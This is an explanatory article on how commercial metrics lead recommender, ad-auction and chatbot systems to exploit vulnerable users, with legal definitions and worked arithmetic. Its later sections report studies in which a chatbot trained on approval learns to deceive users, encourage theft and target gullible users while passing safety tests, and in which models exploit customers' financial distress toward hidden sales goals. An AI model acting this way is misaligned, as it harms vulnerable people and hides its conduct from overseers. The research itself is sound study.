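# How commercial objectives lead marketing systems to exploit vulnerable users

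## What does it mean for a marketing system to exploit a vulnerable user?

Software chooses most of the adverts, products and posts that people see online by predicting what they will respond to. Companies build this software to increase a measure linked to revenue, such as purchases, clicks or hours of use. This becomes a problem when the people most likely to respond are also the ones who will be harmed by responding.

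In a hypothetical case, a social media site shows two people the same advert for a risky investment with high promised returns. One owns her home and has savings to spare. She invests a small sum, loses it and is annoyed. The other is three months behind on his rent and wants a way out of debt. He borrows to invest, loses the money and, as a result, loses his flat. The advertiser may well have paid the same amount to reach each of them.

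### How the advert reached them

The posts around the advert came from a recommender, a system that predicts what each user will respond to and ranks content or products accordingly. The advert itself won its place in an ad auction, an automated process that decides which ad fills each slot and what the advertiser pays. Besides the advertiser's bid, platforms usually consider a prediction of how the user will react.

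The advertiser pays for conversions, the actions it wants people to take. In this case, a conversion is opening an account and depositing money. The site earns more when people stay longer, so it also tracks engagement, which is how much people use the service, measured in clicks, visits, replies or time. Neither company can easily measure whether the advert left the two investors better off. Clicks and conversions therefore serve as proxy metrics, measurable numbers that stand in for something harder to measure. If the company makes conversions the objective, meaning the quantity it builds or trains the system to maximize, the homeowner's spare cash and the tenant's borrowed money each count as one success.

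Companies refine their marketing with A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. The law professor Ryan Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), pointed out that a company can experiment this way on thousands of consumers at once, without the formalities of a laboratory. Say half the audience sees "Grow your savings" and the other half sees "Out of debt by Christmas", and the second brings in more deposits. The company keeps that line without having to find out who the extra depositors were.

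### Who counts as vulnerable

Here, vulnerability means a lasting trait or temporary state that makes a person more likely than others to act against their own interests when prompted.

Consumer law has mostly defined vulnerability by lasting traits. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 judges selling practices against an "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. It makes an exception for identifiable groups whose mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity leaves them less able to cope. Children easily fit this exception, and people with an addiction fit it fairly well. An advantage of fixed groups is that a trader can know in advance whom to leave alone.

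The tenant in the example does not fit well into a definition of vulnerability based on illness, age or gullibility. He is vulnerable because he is short of money, and in two years he may be solvent. Grief and late-night tiredness can also make people temporarily vulnerable. Marketers have noticed such states. Calo describes a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and that advised companies to sell beauty products in these "prime vulnerability moments". He also imagines a doughnut shop that texts dieters when they are least likely to resist.

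People differ in more than their susceptibility to a pitch. *When the Internet Gets Under Our Skin*, an article on consumer law and connected devices, cites the legal scholar Peter Cartwright's list of sources of vulnerability: difficulty in understanding information, exposure to pressure selling, lack of affordable choices, difficulty in getting redress, and greater damage from a bad choice. The last concerns the consequences of a decision rather than its likelihood, and it accounts for much of the difference between the homeowner and the tenant. Even if both had been equally easy to tempt, the loss would have hurt him far more.

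Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that most if not all consumers in digital markets are potentially vulnerable. They borrow a distinction from moral philosophy between dispositional vulnerability, a weakness that could surface under the right conditions, and occurrent vulnerability, a weakness that has surfaced. Everyone has biases and bad days, so everyone has the dispositional kind. Digital markets give companies a means of finding the conditions that bring it out. An app or website records what each visitor does, and its owner can change it at any time and show different versions to different visitors. The company can keep trying variations until it learns what works on whom. One person gives in on hearing what friends have bought, another when the button that suits the seller is the most prominent one on the screen. On this view,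 a company that holds a record of what works on each customer, a "persuasion profile", has made its customers dispositionally vulnerable even if it never uses the profile.

Helberger and colleagues add that people are not equally at risk, and that a technically skilled user will resist more than a naive one. Their claim that vulnerability is universal has critics, several of whom they discuss. The political theorist Alyson Cole objects that a concept this broad hides the needs of particular groups. Norbert Reich, a scholar of consumer law, wanted to distinguish vulnerability from ordinary consumer weakness.

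Policy bodies are split too. The OECD, in *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023), found that vulnerability may now affect most, if not all, consumers. The think tank CERRE, in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), saw no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer benchmark and suggested writing recent court rulings into the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. The two positions may differ less in practice, because the EU's top court held in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) cite that ruling.

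The universal claim is most convincing as a claim about what the technology makes possible. It gives no estimate of how often companies do it, and it is little help in deciding whom to protect first. A comparative definition still lets us ask whom to protect first, and it also covers temporary vulnerability. The tenant is vulnerable this winter compared with the homeowner and with himself in a better year.

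### Where persuasion ends

Sellers have long exploited buyers' weaknesses. In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, whose work Calo builds on, used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit cognitive limits that nearly everyone shares. For example, prices end in .99 because $9.99 feels closer to nine dollars than to ten. Hanson and Kysar also argued that competition pushes firms to do this, because firms that exploit these limits could drive out those that don't.

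A good salesperson reads a customer's watch and way of talking, and may spot a weakness, but has limited information and cannot remake the shop for each customer. Mass advertising reaches millions with one pitch. Calo argues that digital selling combines personal tailoring with mass reach, which he calls "the systemization of the personal". In his example, a toothpaste ad presents the product as a best seller to a shopper who follows the crowd, and as available only "while supplies last" to one who reacts to scarcity. He admits that he is partly speculating about how far firms will go, but notes that "sucker lists" of vulnerable consumers were already on sale. In a published response, Vladeck accepted Calo's description of the power of digital marketing but thought that some factors may reduce the risks, and that regulators could do more with their existing powers than Calo allowed.

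For Calo, the warning sign that personalised selling has become wrong is influence combined with "divergent interests", where the seller gains from what the buyer would be better off not doing. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead distinguishes three kinds of influence by how they work. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, by offering reasons or incentives. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, and the victim knows it. Manipulation is hidden influence that steers people's decisions without their awareness, so that afterwards they cannot say whose reasons they acted on. The practices that worry these philosophers are hidden and targeted, and they exploit some weakness in how people decide. Only hiddenness is necessary for manipulation, though closer targeting makes it worse.

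They apply this to the ride-hailing company Uber. Heat maps that mixed predicted demand with real demand count as manipulative because they misled drivers about where they would earn more. Messages telling drivers they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings goal do not count, because the drivers could see what the company was doing. Yet those messages still used a known weakness, people's preoccupation with goals, to keep drivers on the road longer.

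That second verdict shows why manipulation and exploitation need separate names. From here on, exploitation means profiting from a person's vulnerability at that person's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. It can happen openly. The tenant may understand that the advertiser wants his money, and may even guess why he was shown the advert, and still be in no state to turn it down. (A problem gambler who gladly accepts a bonus is a harder case, because he consents.) Manipulation can also happen without exploitation. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who intends to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he should not. His friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulative, even though he ends up better off.

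Ordinary persuasion is not exploitation. When a homeowner reads an accurate description of the risks and decides to gamble a little, the advertiser profits from her choice but not from any weakness.

### Whether exploitation needs intent

Not everyone would include the words "whether or not anyone intended it". Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, because the word implies a manipulator and people already expect accidents and nature to influence them in ways they do not notice. Manipulation in their sense also has to succeed, and evidence of its effect on the people targeted may be difficult or even impossible to get. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that "a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". This test depends on what someone should have foreseen, so it does not require proof of what they intended.

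Automated advertising makes it hard to define exploitation by intent. Suppose a system learns from past conversions that people who visit payday-loan sites late at night tend to click on investment adverts, and it starts showing them more, though no employee told it to find people in debt. If exploitation required intent, this would not count, however many of those people lost their homes. Requiring intent would also let a company protect itself by never checking who its customers were.

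It makes more sense to call the outcome exploitation and then consider who is to blame and how much. An executive who asked to target people in debt is more to blame than a manager who saw in a report that people in debt were converting and left the campaign running. A firm that never checked who it was reaching is to blame for that if the danger was foreseeable. If the danger was not foreseeable, there may be harm to repair even though no one may be to blame.

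### The definition in the EU AI Act

Legislators have met the same problem. As Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, observed, EU policymakers had begun to regulate the exploitation of consumers' biases while the legal meaning of exploitation online was still unclear. The most explicit attempt at a definition is in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright. Those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(b) deals with vulnerability and has four conditions, all of which must hold:

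1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. This has the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting that person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

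The Commission's non-binding guidelines define the terms. Age covers both under-18s and older people. Disability means long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. The social and economic category, which matters a good deal for the tenant, was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal as Helberger and colleagues describe it. It covers extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and may extend to temporary states such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. By the same reasoning, grief and tiredness would not count either, and addiction has no category of its own. Someone in one of those states would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

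The distortion of behaviour must be substantial, but unlike Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The reasoning is that the vulnerability has already reduced that ability. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on severity, scale, duration and how vulnerable the victims are, so a loss that is tolerable for most adults may be significant for a child. There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the changed behaviour and the harm. Because fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the European Commission wants the bans read narrowly.

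Ordinary advertising stays lawful. Under the Commission's guidelines, personalising ads to a user's preferences is not in itself manipulative, and neither is pursuing engagement in ways that respect people's autonomy and do no significant harm. Targeting by phone model, size of city or travel habits is also outside Article 5(1)(b), even though these can indicate income. The Commission's examples of prohibited systems include an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial straits. Another example, under the rules on manipulation, is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

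The tenant's case would be strong if the advertiser had aimed an AI system at people in debt. It is less clear if the system came to target them without the advertiser intending it. Article 5(1)(b) does not require intent, but under the guidelines a system that disproportionately affects disadvantaged people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such people and that significant harm is reasonably likely, but fails to correct it. Ignorance is not a safe defence, because the guidelines also take into account whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

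## How does a revenue target become something an algorithm maximises?

A ranking algorithm cannot act on an instruction such as "raise revenue by 10% this year". The year's revenue is a single number that arrives in twelve months' time, whereas the software has a fraction of a second to choose among thousands of posts or adverts for one person. People inside the company therefore translate the target into something a computer can calculate for each user and each item. A hypothetical shopping app might do it like this:

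| Step | In the shopping app | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Company target | Raise yearly revenue by 10% | Executives, who answer to the board and investors |
| Team goal | The home-page team must add 3% to purchases this quarter | The head of product |
| Metric | Purchases per user within seven days of a visit | Product managers and analysts |
| Training label | "Yes" if the user bought the item within a day of seeing it, otherwise "no" | Engineers |
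| What the user sees | The twenty items with the highest predicted chance of purchase | The software, using a formula the engineers wrote |
| New data | Records of who bought and who scrolled past | Users, but only among the items they saw |
| Retraining | The model learns overnight from the day's records | The software, on a schedule the engineers set |

A training label is the answer that a model learns to predict, which here is "bought within a day". Someone who buys a coat at two in the morning and returns it three weeks later counts as a success in every row except perhaps the first. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the executives asked for revenue and the engineers picked a label they could collect by the next day.

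### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube is the best-known case of a company target turning into a ranking objective. Its recommender used to favour videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, and its leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018) describes how Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who ran search and recommendations, emailed his boss in 2011 to argue for "watch time, and only watch time". He reasoned that people who watched for longer were happier with what they had found. Longer viewing also lets YouTube show more adverts.

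A goal of a billion hours of watch time has to become a score for one video and one viewer. Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained how in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a model on records of which videos people had clicked and which they had passed over, and weighted each click by how long the person then watched. The model's output approximates the expected watch time each time a video is shown.

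Suppose a video is shown 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, each followed by four minutes of viewing. It averages 0.2 minutes of watch time per showing. A rival with a lurid thumbnail gets 100 clicks from the same number of showings, but people leave after 30 seconds, so it averages 0.05 minutes. The rival ranks first by clicks but second by watch time. In this respect, the new objective of watch time was better for viewers than the old one of clicks.

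Even small gains were then worth pursuing. Goodrow recalled looking for changes that added 0.1% or 0.2% to watch time, and finding about 150 of them in 2016. YouTube reached its billion-hour target that October. The team did sometimes put other concerns ahead of watch time. It stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos even though this initially reduced watch time by half a percent. By Goodrow's account, watch time recovered within months.

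YouTube later added measures of satisfaction. In a 2021 company blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of viewers who aren't surveyed. In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. This is all YouTube's own account. The surveys can also miss excessive viewing, because someone who stays up watching until 3 a.m. may sincerely give every video five stars.

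### A feed as a weighted sum

Once a company wants to count several responses, it has to decide how much each one matters. The usual solution is to predict the probability of each action, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … − (weight of a report × probability of a report)

*Instagram Explore*, an account of how Instagram picks posts for its Explore page, gives a formula of this kind that adds predicted clicks and likes and subtracts predicted taps on "see less". Instagram's engineers called it the "value model" and described it as their approximation of the value each item brings to a user, but that name overstates what the formula measures, since it only combines predicted taps.

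X, formerly Twitter, likewise describes the final score in its For You feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on 13 August 2026 the company published the weights it was using. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the published code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The weights apply to the predicted chance that the viewer will take each action, rather than to a count of past likes and reports, so rare actions need large weights to make a difference to the score.

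Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A second, more infuriating post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, and scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Even if the second post also carries a 0.02% chance of a report, which takes off about 0.047, it still ranks above the one that more people would have liked. (These probabilities are invented. The weights are X's.)

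The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights and keep changing them. According to Mick's unofficial log in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X lowered the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, in four steps that each made the feed slightly more responsive to displeasure.

Ads can be included in the same sum. *UGR* (2026) describes a shopping feed in which ads and ordinary recommendations compete for the same places. Each item gets a recommendation score, and an ad gets an extra amount equal to its predicted click rate times the advertiser's bid times a factor called alpha. Alpha sets how much weight the feed gives to what the advertiser will pay, relative to what the user seems to want. If the company doubles alpha, ads move up the page even if users' tastes haven't changed.

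### The auction score

On social media, ads usually compete with each other in a separate auction. *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, an older guide from the company itself, sets out the standard score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the ad to this person will produce that result. It comes from a propensity model, which predicts how likely a given customer is to take a given action. "User value" is the quality term, which covers the experience after the click, how often the person has already seen the ad, and predicted and actual reactions to it, both positive and negative.

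*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with an "ad quality score" as the last term, and adds that Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities. The advertiser usually sets a budget, and Meta automatically bids for each user on the advertiser's behalf without reporting the individual bids.

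The advertiser's main decision is which goal to set. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, Facebook uses that goal to decide who gets the ad, so an advertiser that asks for app installs reaches people who are more likely to install the app. The system then bids high when showing the ad is likely to achieve the goal and low when it is not, as Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* explains. An advertiser can therefore reach an unusual group of people without describing them.

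### How a fraudulent advert finds its audience

An invented example, which leaves out the quality term, shows the danger. A retailer bids $20 per purchase, and the model predicts that 0.1% of showings will lead to a purchase, whoever the user is. A fraudulent investment scheme bids $100 per sign-up, because each victim is worth far more to it than a shopper is to the retailer. Most people ignore the scheme, but some, like the indebted tenant in the earlier example, are ten times as likely to sign up.

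| | Retailer ($20 per purchase) | Fraudulent scheme ($100 per sign-up) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 0.1% × $20 = $0.020 | 0.01% × $100 = $0.010 | Retailer |
| Susceptible user | 0.1% × $20 = $0.020 | 0.1% × $100 = $0.100 | Scheme |

The scheme wins wherever its predicted rate is above 0.02%. Nothing in the system represents vulnerability, but the advert still reaches vulnerable people because the prediction is right. A cruder model that gave everyone the average rate would have protected them. If one user in a hundred is susceptible, the average rate is about 0.011%, so the scheme would be worth $0.011 per showing and would always lose to the retailer.

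Prices make this worse. In the second-price auction that *UGR* describes, the winner pays only the minimum it needs to keep its place. With these two bidders, the scheme pays $0.020 to reach the susceptible user, or $20 per victim, although it would have paid $100. The retailer pays $0.010 to reach the typical user, so the platform earns twice as much from showing the harmful ad.

A quality term could prevent this, but it would have to be large. The scheme leads by $0.080 for the susceptible user, so a deduction of two or three cents changes nothing. A term built on user reactions may also be weakest where it matters most, since a person who believes the offer is unlikely to hide or report it. (Platforms can also act on suspicion of fraud directly, as Meta does with "penalty bids", which make suspected fraudsters pay more to win.)

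### Bidding for the most valuable customers

The retailer above pays the same for every purchase, but many advertisers would rather pay more for bigger ones, and the platforms let them. Meta's *Optimize Your App Ad* describes a value setting that looks for the people likely to generate the most revenue in a given period. Google's *About Maximize conversion value bidding* explains that advertisers define value themselves, for example as sales revenue or profit margin, and that the system may bid higher in auctions where it predicts more value.

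The calculation now multiplies the probability of purchase by the expected amount spent. Suppose the retailer will pay one dollar in advertising for every five dollars of sales. Two people each have a 0.1% chance of buying, but one would spend about $100 and the other about $1,000. Showing the ad to the first person is worth $0.02 and to the second $0.20, again regardless of whether they would spend spare cash or borrowed money.

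Advertisers can go further and bid on customer lifetime value, the profit they expect from one customer over the whole relationship. On Meta, they can attach a predicted lifetime value when they report that someone has started a trial or subscription. Google's *About customer lifecycle goals* describes a mode that bids more for high-value new customers than for ordinary new ones.

A customer's lifetime spending takes too long to observe, so engineers use a shorter period. *Mobile Gamer Lifetime Value Prediction via Objective Decomposition and Reconstruction* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at TapTap, a Chinese gaming platform that sells adverts for mobile games. The model is trained to predict what a person will spend within 24 hours of clicking to get a game. Nearly 95% of the gamers in the data paid nothing, and most purchases by the rest were at a few standard prices,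 such as 6, 30 or 128 yuan. The model predicts how many purchases a person will make at each price and adds up the money.

TapTap used these predictions in its live bidding. In an A/B test on equal halves of its traffic, the new model raised advertisers' 24-hour return by more than 20% compared with an established one. This large commercial gain came from better identifying people who spend quickly. Neither the label nor the test measured what happened to heavy spenders in their second month, after the credit card bill had arrived.

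TapTap's choice may not be typical. *SHORE* (2025), another study of games, tracks spending for much longer and finds that spending after day 60 adds almost nothing to total revenue. But even a two-month window measures only what customers paid, not how paying affected them.

### What the system learns from its own choices

Each choice produces the data for the next one. In offline tests, Li and colleagues mimicked live use by updating their model with one day's records and using it to predict the next day's spending. Within about a day, a model updated on that schedule can pick up a new pattern in who responds, without anyone deciding that it should.

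The records are also skewed. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that users can respond only to what they see, so a missing click may mean only that the item never appeared. Advertisers' spending can also skew the data. UGR's designers noticed that past exposures in the shopping feed partly reflected advertisers' bids, and that training a model directly on them would confuse some of the effect of that spending with users' taste. They built their system to separate the two.

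This loop can lead a system to do the opposite of what its owners intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform that was trying to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

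Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. When the campaign showed them celebrities, they responded, and the system learned to show them more. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign caused the extra use. Their explanation of why it did is inferred from logs of what people saw and did afterwards, though the effect outlasted the videos, which supports it.

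They also describe the result as a better match between content and users' true preferences. That seems too generous a description of viewing at three in the morning, when the viewer may well prefer to be asleep. An objective based on engagement counts that viewing the same whether or not it matches what the viewer prefers.

### Which changes a company keeps

Retraining updates a model within a design that people have already chosen. Changes to the design, such as a new weight or label, normally go through an A/B test. Typically, a change launches only if it improves the target metric without breaking a guardrail, which is a limit on how much a chosen number may worsen. A team might require more purchases per user while letting page loading slow by at most 1% and complaints rise by at most 10%. Guardrails can also protect the company's income. Meta, for instance, limited how much revenue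 its work against scam ads could cost.

*MARCO* (2026) describes one example of this routine, a model that predicts conversions from Meta's adverts. Meta introduced the model in several launches. It tested each one in a separate experiment on its own slice of traffic and compared the results with those of randomly chosen users who did not get the change. Every launch brought gains, and together the launches came to cover a substantial fraction of Meta's ad traffic.

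The launch rule works as a second optimiser on top of the first. Hundreds of employees propose changes for various reasons, and the ones that raise the metric survive, as the line "Out of debt by Christmas" did in the earlier example.

A target metric can mislead badly, as a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed. Ron Kohavi and colleagues describe in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (2012) how the bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A team with a quarterly revenue goal might have kept the change without investigating the increase, but Kohavi and colleagues recognised the result as a failure and argued for judging changes partly by whether people come back more often.

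Software is now taking over part of this work. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, used one AI agent to edit a document of instructions for tuning the advertising system. A second agent followed the document and changed the settings, and A/B tests supplied the results. The outcomes that mattered were "long-term", which here means within seven days. Because these took days to arrive, another model predicted them from the first day's data.

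### How harm disappears from an average

Suppose a site tests a new way of ranking adverts on a million users for two weeks, with another million as a comparison group. The change raises revenue by five cents per user, or $50,000. It also leads 500 more people into a scheme that costs them $2,000 each, or $1 million.

The site doesn't record its users' losses, because they happen on someone else's website. If it did, the average would make the problem obvious, with a dollar lost per user for every five cents gained. The site does record complaints, and the comparison group made 2,000 of them during the test. Of the 500 victims, perhaps a hundred realise what has happened and complain before the two weeks are up. That brings the new version's total to 2,100, a rise of 5%, which is below the guardrail's 10% limit. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 64 complaints between two groups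 of this size, so a careful analyst would hesitate to call the extra hundred a real effect.

The other 400 victims may find out in the third week or the third month, after the change has gone live for everyone. By then there is no comparison group unless the company has kept one. A satisfaction survey would hardly help, because if all 500 victims dropped their rating from four stars to one, the average across a million users would fall by 0.0015 stars.

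A longer test would catch some of this, and so would a separate look at the people most affected, if the company knew who they were. Engineers already look at small groups separately when those groups matter to revenue. *CC-OR-Net* (Zhao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes work on customer lifetime value at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, where the rare customers known as "whales" bring in most of the money. Whales are so few that they barely affect a model's overall error, so most models undervalue them. Zhao and colleagues called this a critical failure for business and built a separate component for the top segment. They could build it because Meituan had a record of what every whale had spent. For the 500 people in the example, the site has only a hundred complaints, mixed in with two thousand others.

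## Can an optimiser single out vulnerable people without being told to?

In the auction example, the fraudulent scheme reached susceptible people because a model correctly predicted their behaviour, but the numbers were invented. Evidence that real systems can do the same comes partly from simulations, in which researchers can inspect everything, although the users are software. The rest comes from records of what real people did and saw, where the cause is harder to establish.

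### A chatbot trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it further to win users' approval. No real people took part. In most of the experiments a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. One round of training had four steps:

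1. The chatbot replied to a batch of invented users, each with a different problem.
2. The simulated users rated the replies.
3. The researchers kept the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as "thumbs up" examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down".
4. They adjusted the chatbot to make the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely, then began again with the new version.

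In the first runs every simulated user was "gameable", meaning they could give harmful replies a good rating. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, and to encourage drinking, gambling and theft in conversations that resembled therapy. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

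Training unsurprisingly produces bad advice when every user rewards it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a small gameable minority. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or dependent and that the others were independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

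Some simple arithmetic shows why so small a minority is enough. Let q be the chance that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can read about them. Say a harmful reply gains g rating points from a gameable user and loses l points from anyone else. It raises the expected rating when

q × g > (1 − q) × l

Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers any other user's. Harmful replies then raise the expected rating only when the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. If the chatbot knows nothing about individuals, that probability is 2% for everyone, and harmful replies lower the total rating. If it has informative notes about each user, the probability is close to 100% for a few users and close to zero for the rest. The chatbot then gets the highest total rating by giving harmful replies only to those few, however rare they are.

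The chatbot could single out gameable users even without hints about gullibility. Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference in the notes, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue. The chatbot picked up this pattern faster than it had with gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with users described as gullible. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. However, half the users in these extra tests were gameable, so wrong guesses mattered much less than they would have at 2%. The tests show that almost any cue will do, but leave open how faint a cue would still work when vulnerable people are rare.

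### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It also improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a company.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking.

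Public tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because general tests rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The chatbot's written reasoning was little help in detecting it either, since it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, and instructed a model to play them. It therefore gives no estimate of how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, because people like to hear that they are right and often rate advice before its consequences appear. It seems reasonable to test this against real ratings, as other researchers have since done.

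### What real users reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract "love" reactions, the hearts that users leave on about one reply in a thousand. The training combined predicted hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety, and the team tested three versions on at least a million prompts each from live users. The version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that put no weight on them, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Lonely or distressed people may be more common in those conversations, but the type of conversation is a poor measure of who is vulnerable.

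The model that predicted hearts also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Williams and colleagues built much the same incentive into their simulation. However, the most conspicuous habit the chatbot learned, saying goodbye too often, was irritating but hardly exploitative. It learned this because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated classifier flagged those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution. The most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were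 well below average where users had acted on Claude's words in ways they often regretted, but above average where users had come to believe something false, so ratings seem to reflect harm only when the user has noticed it.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether optimising for approval would produce more harmful replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and picked those that scored highest on a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer. The share of harmful replies changed little. This is the best evidence against a simple reading of the simulation, because companies use this kind of preference model in training. However, the model was trained on judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and picking the best of 32 replies is a milder form of optimisation than many rounds of training.

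Some models target weaknesses without any further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, set up 15 models as customer assistants in 540 invented scenarios and gave each a hidden one-sentence goal: to get the customer to take an option that the model would not have recommended by itself. This instruction did not mention the customer's weaknesses. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers counted replies that used the customer's situation as a lever and calculated

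targeting = (rise in such replies when the model has a goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same rise for the matched customers)

Across the nine open models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models used one or the other. The open models did not target every weakness, since they used a customer's lack of knowledge to sell less often than they used its opposite. GPT-5.4-mini showed the reverse pattern for money trouble, and advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

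Those models received their goal in words, whereas an advertising system learns from numbers. The experiment also measured what the models wrote, and no real customer had to decide anything. That gap matters, because Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found with 10,101 human participants that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. (Competition could add to the pressure, a possibility that El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, explore with language models that compete for audiences.)

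### When it pays to change people

A recommender might also gain by making people easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analysed systems that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most reward. A recommendation can change a user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks later, so the system could increase its reward by changing opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits "user tampering" if it would recommend something different in at least one situation had it been trained in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

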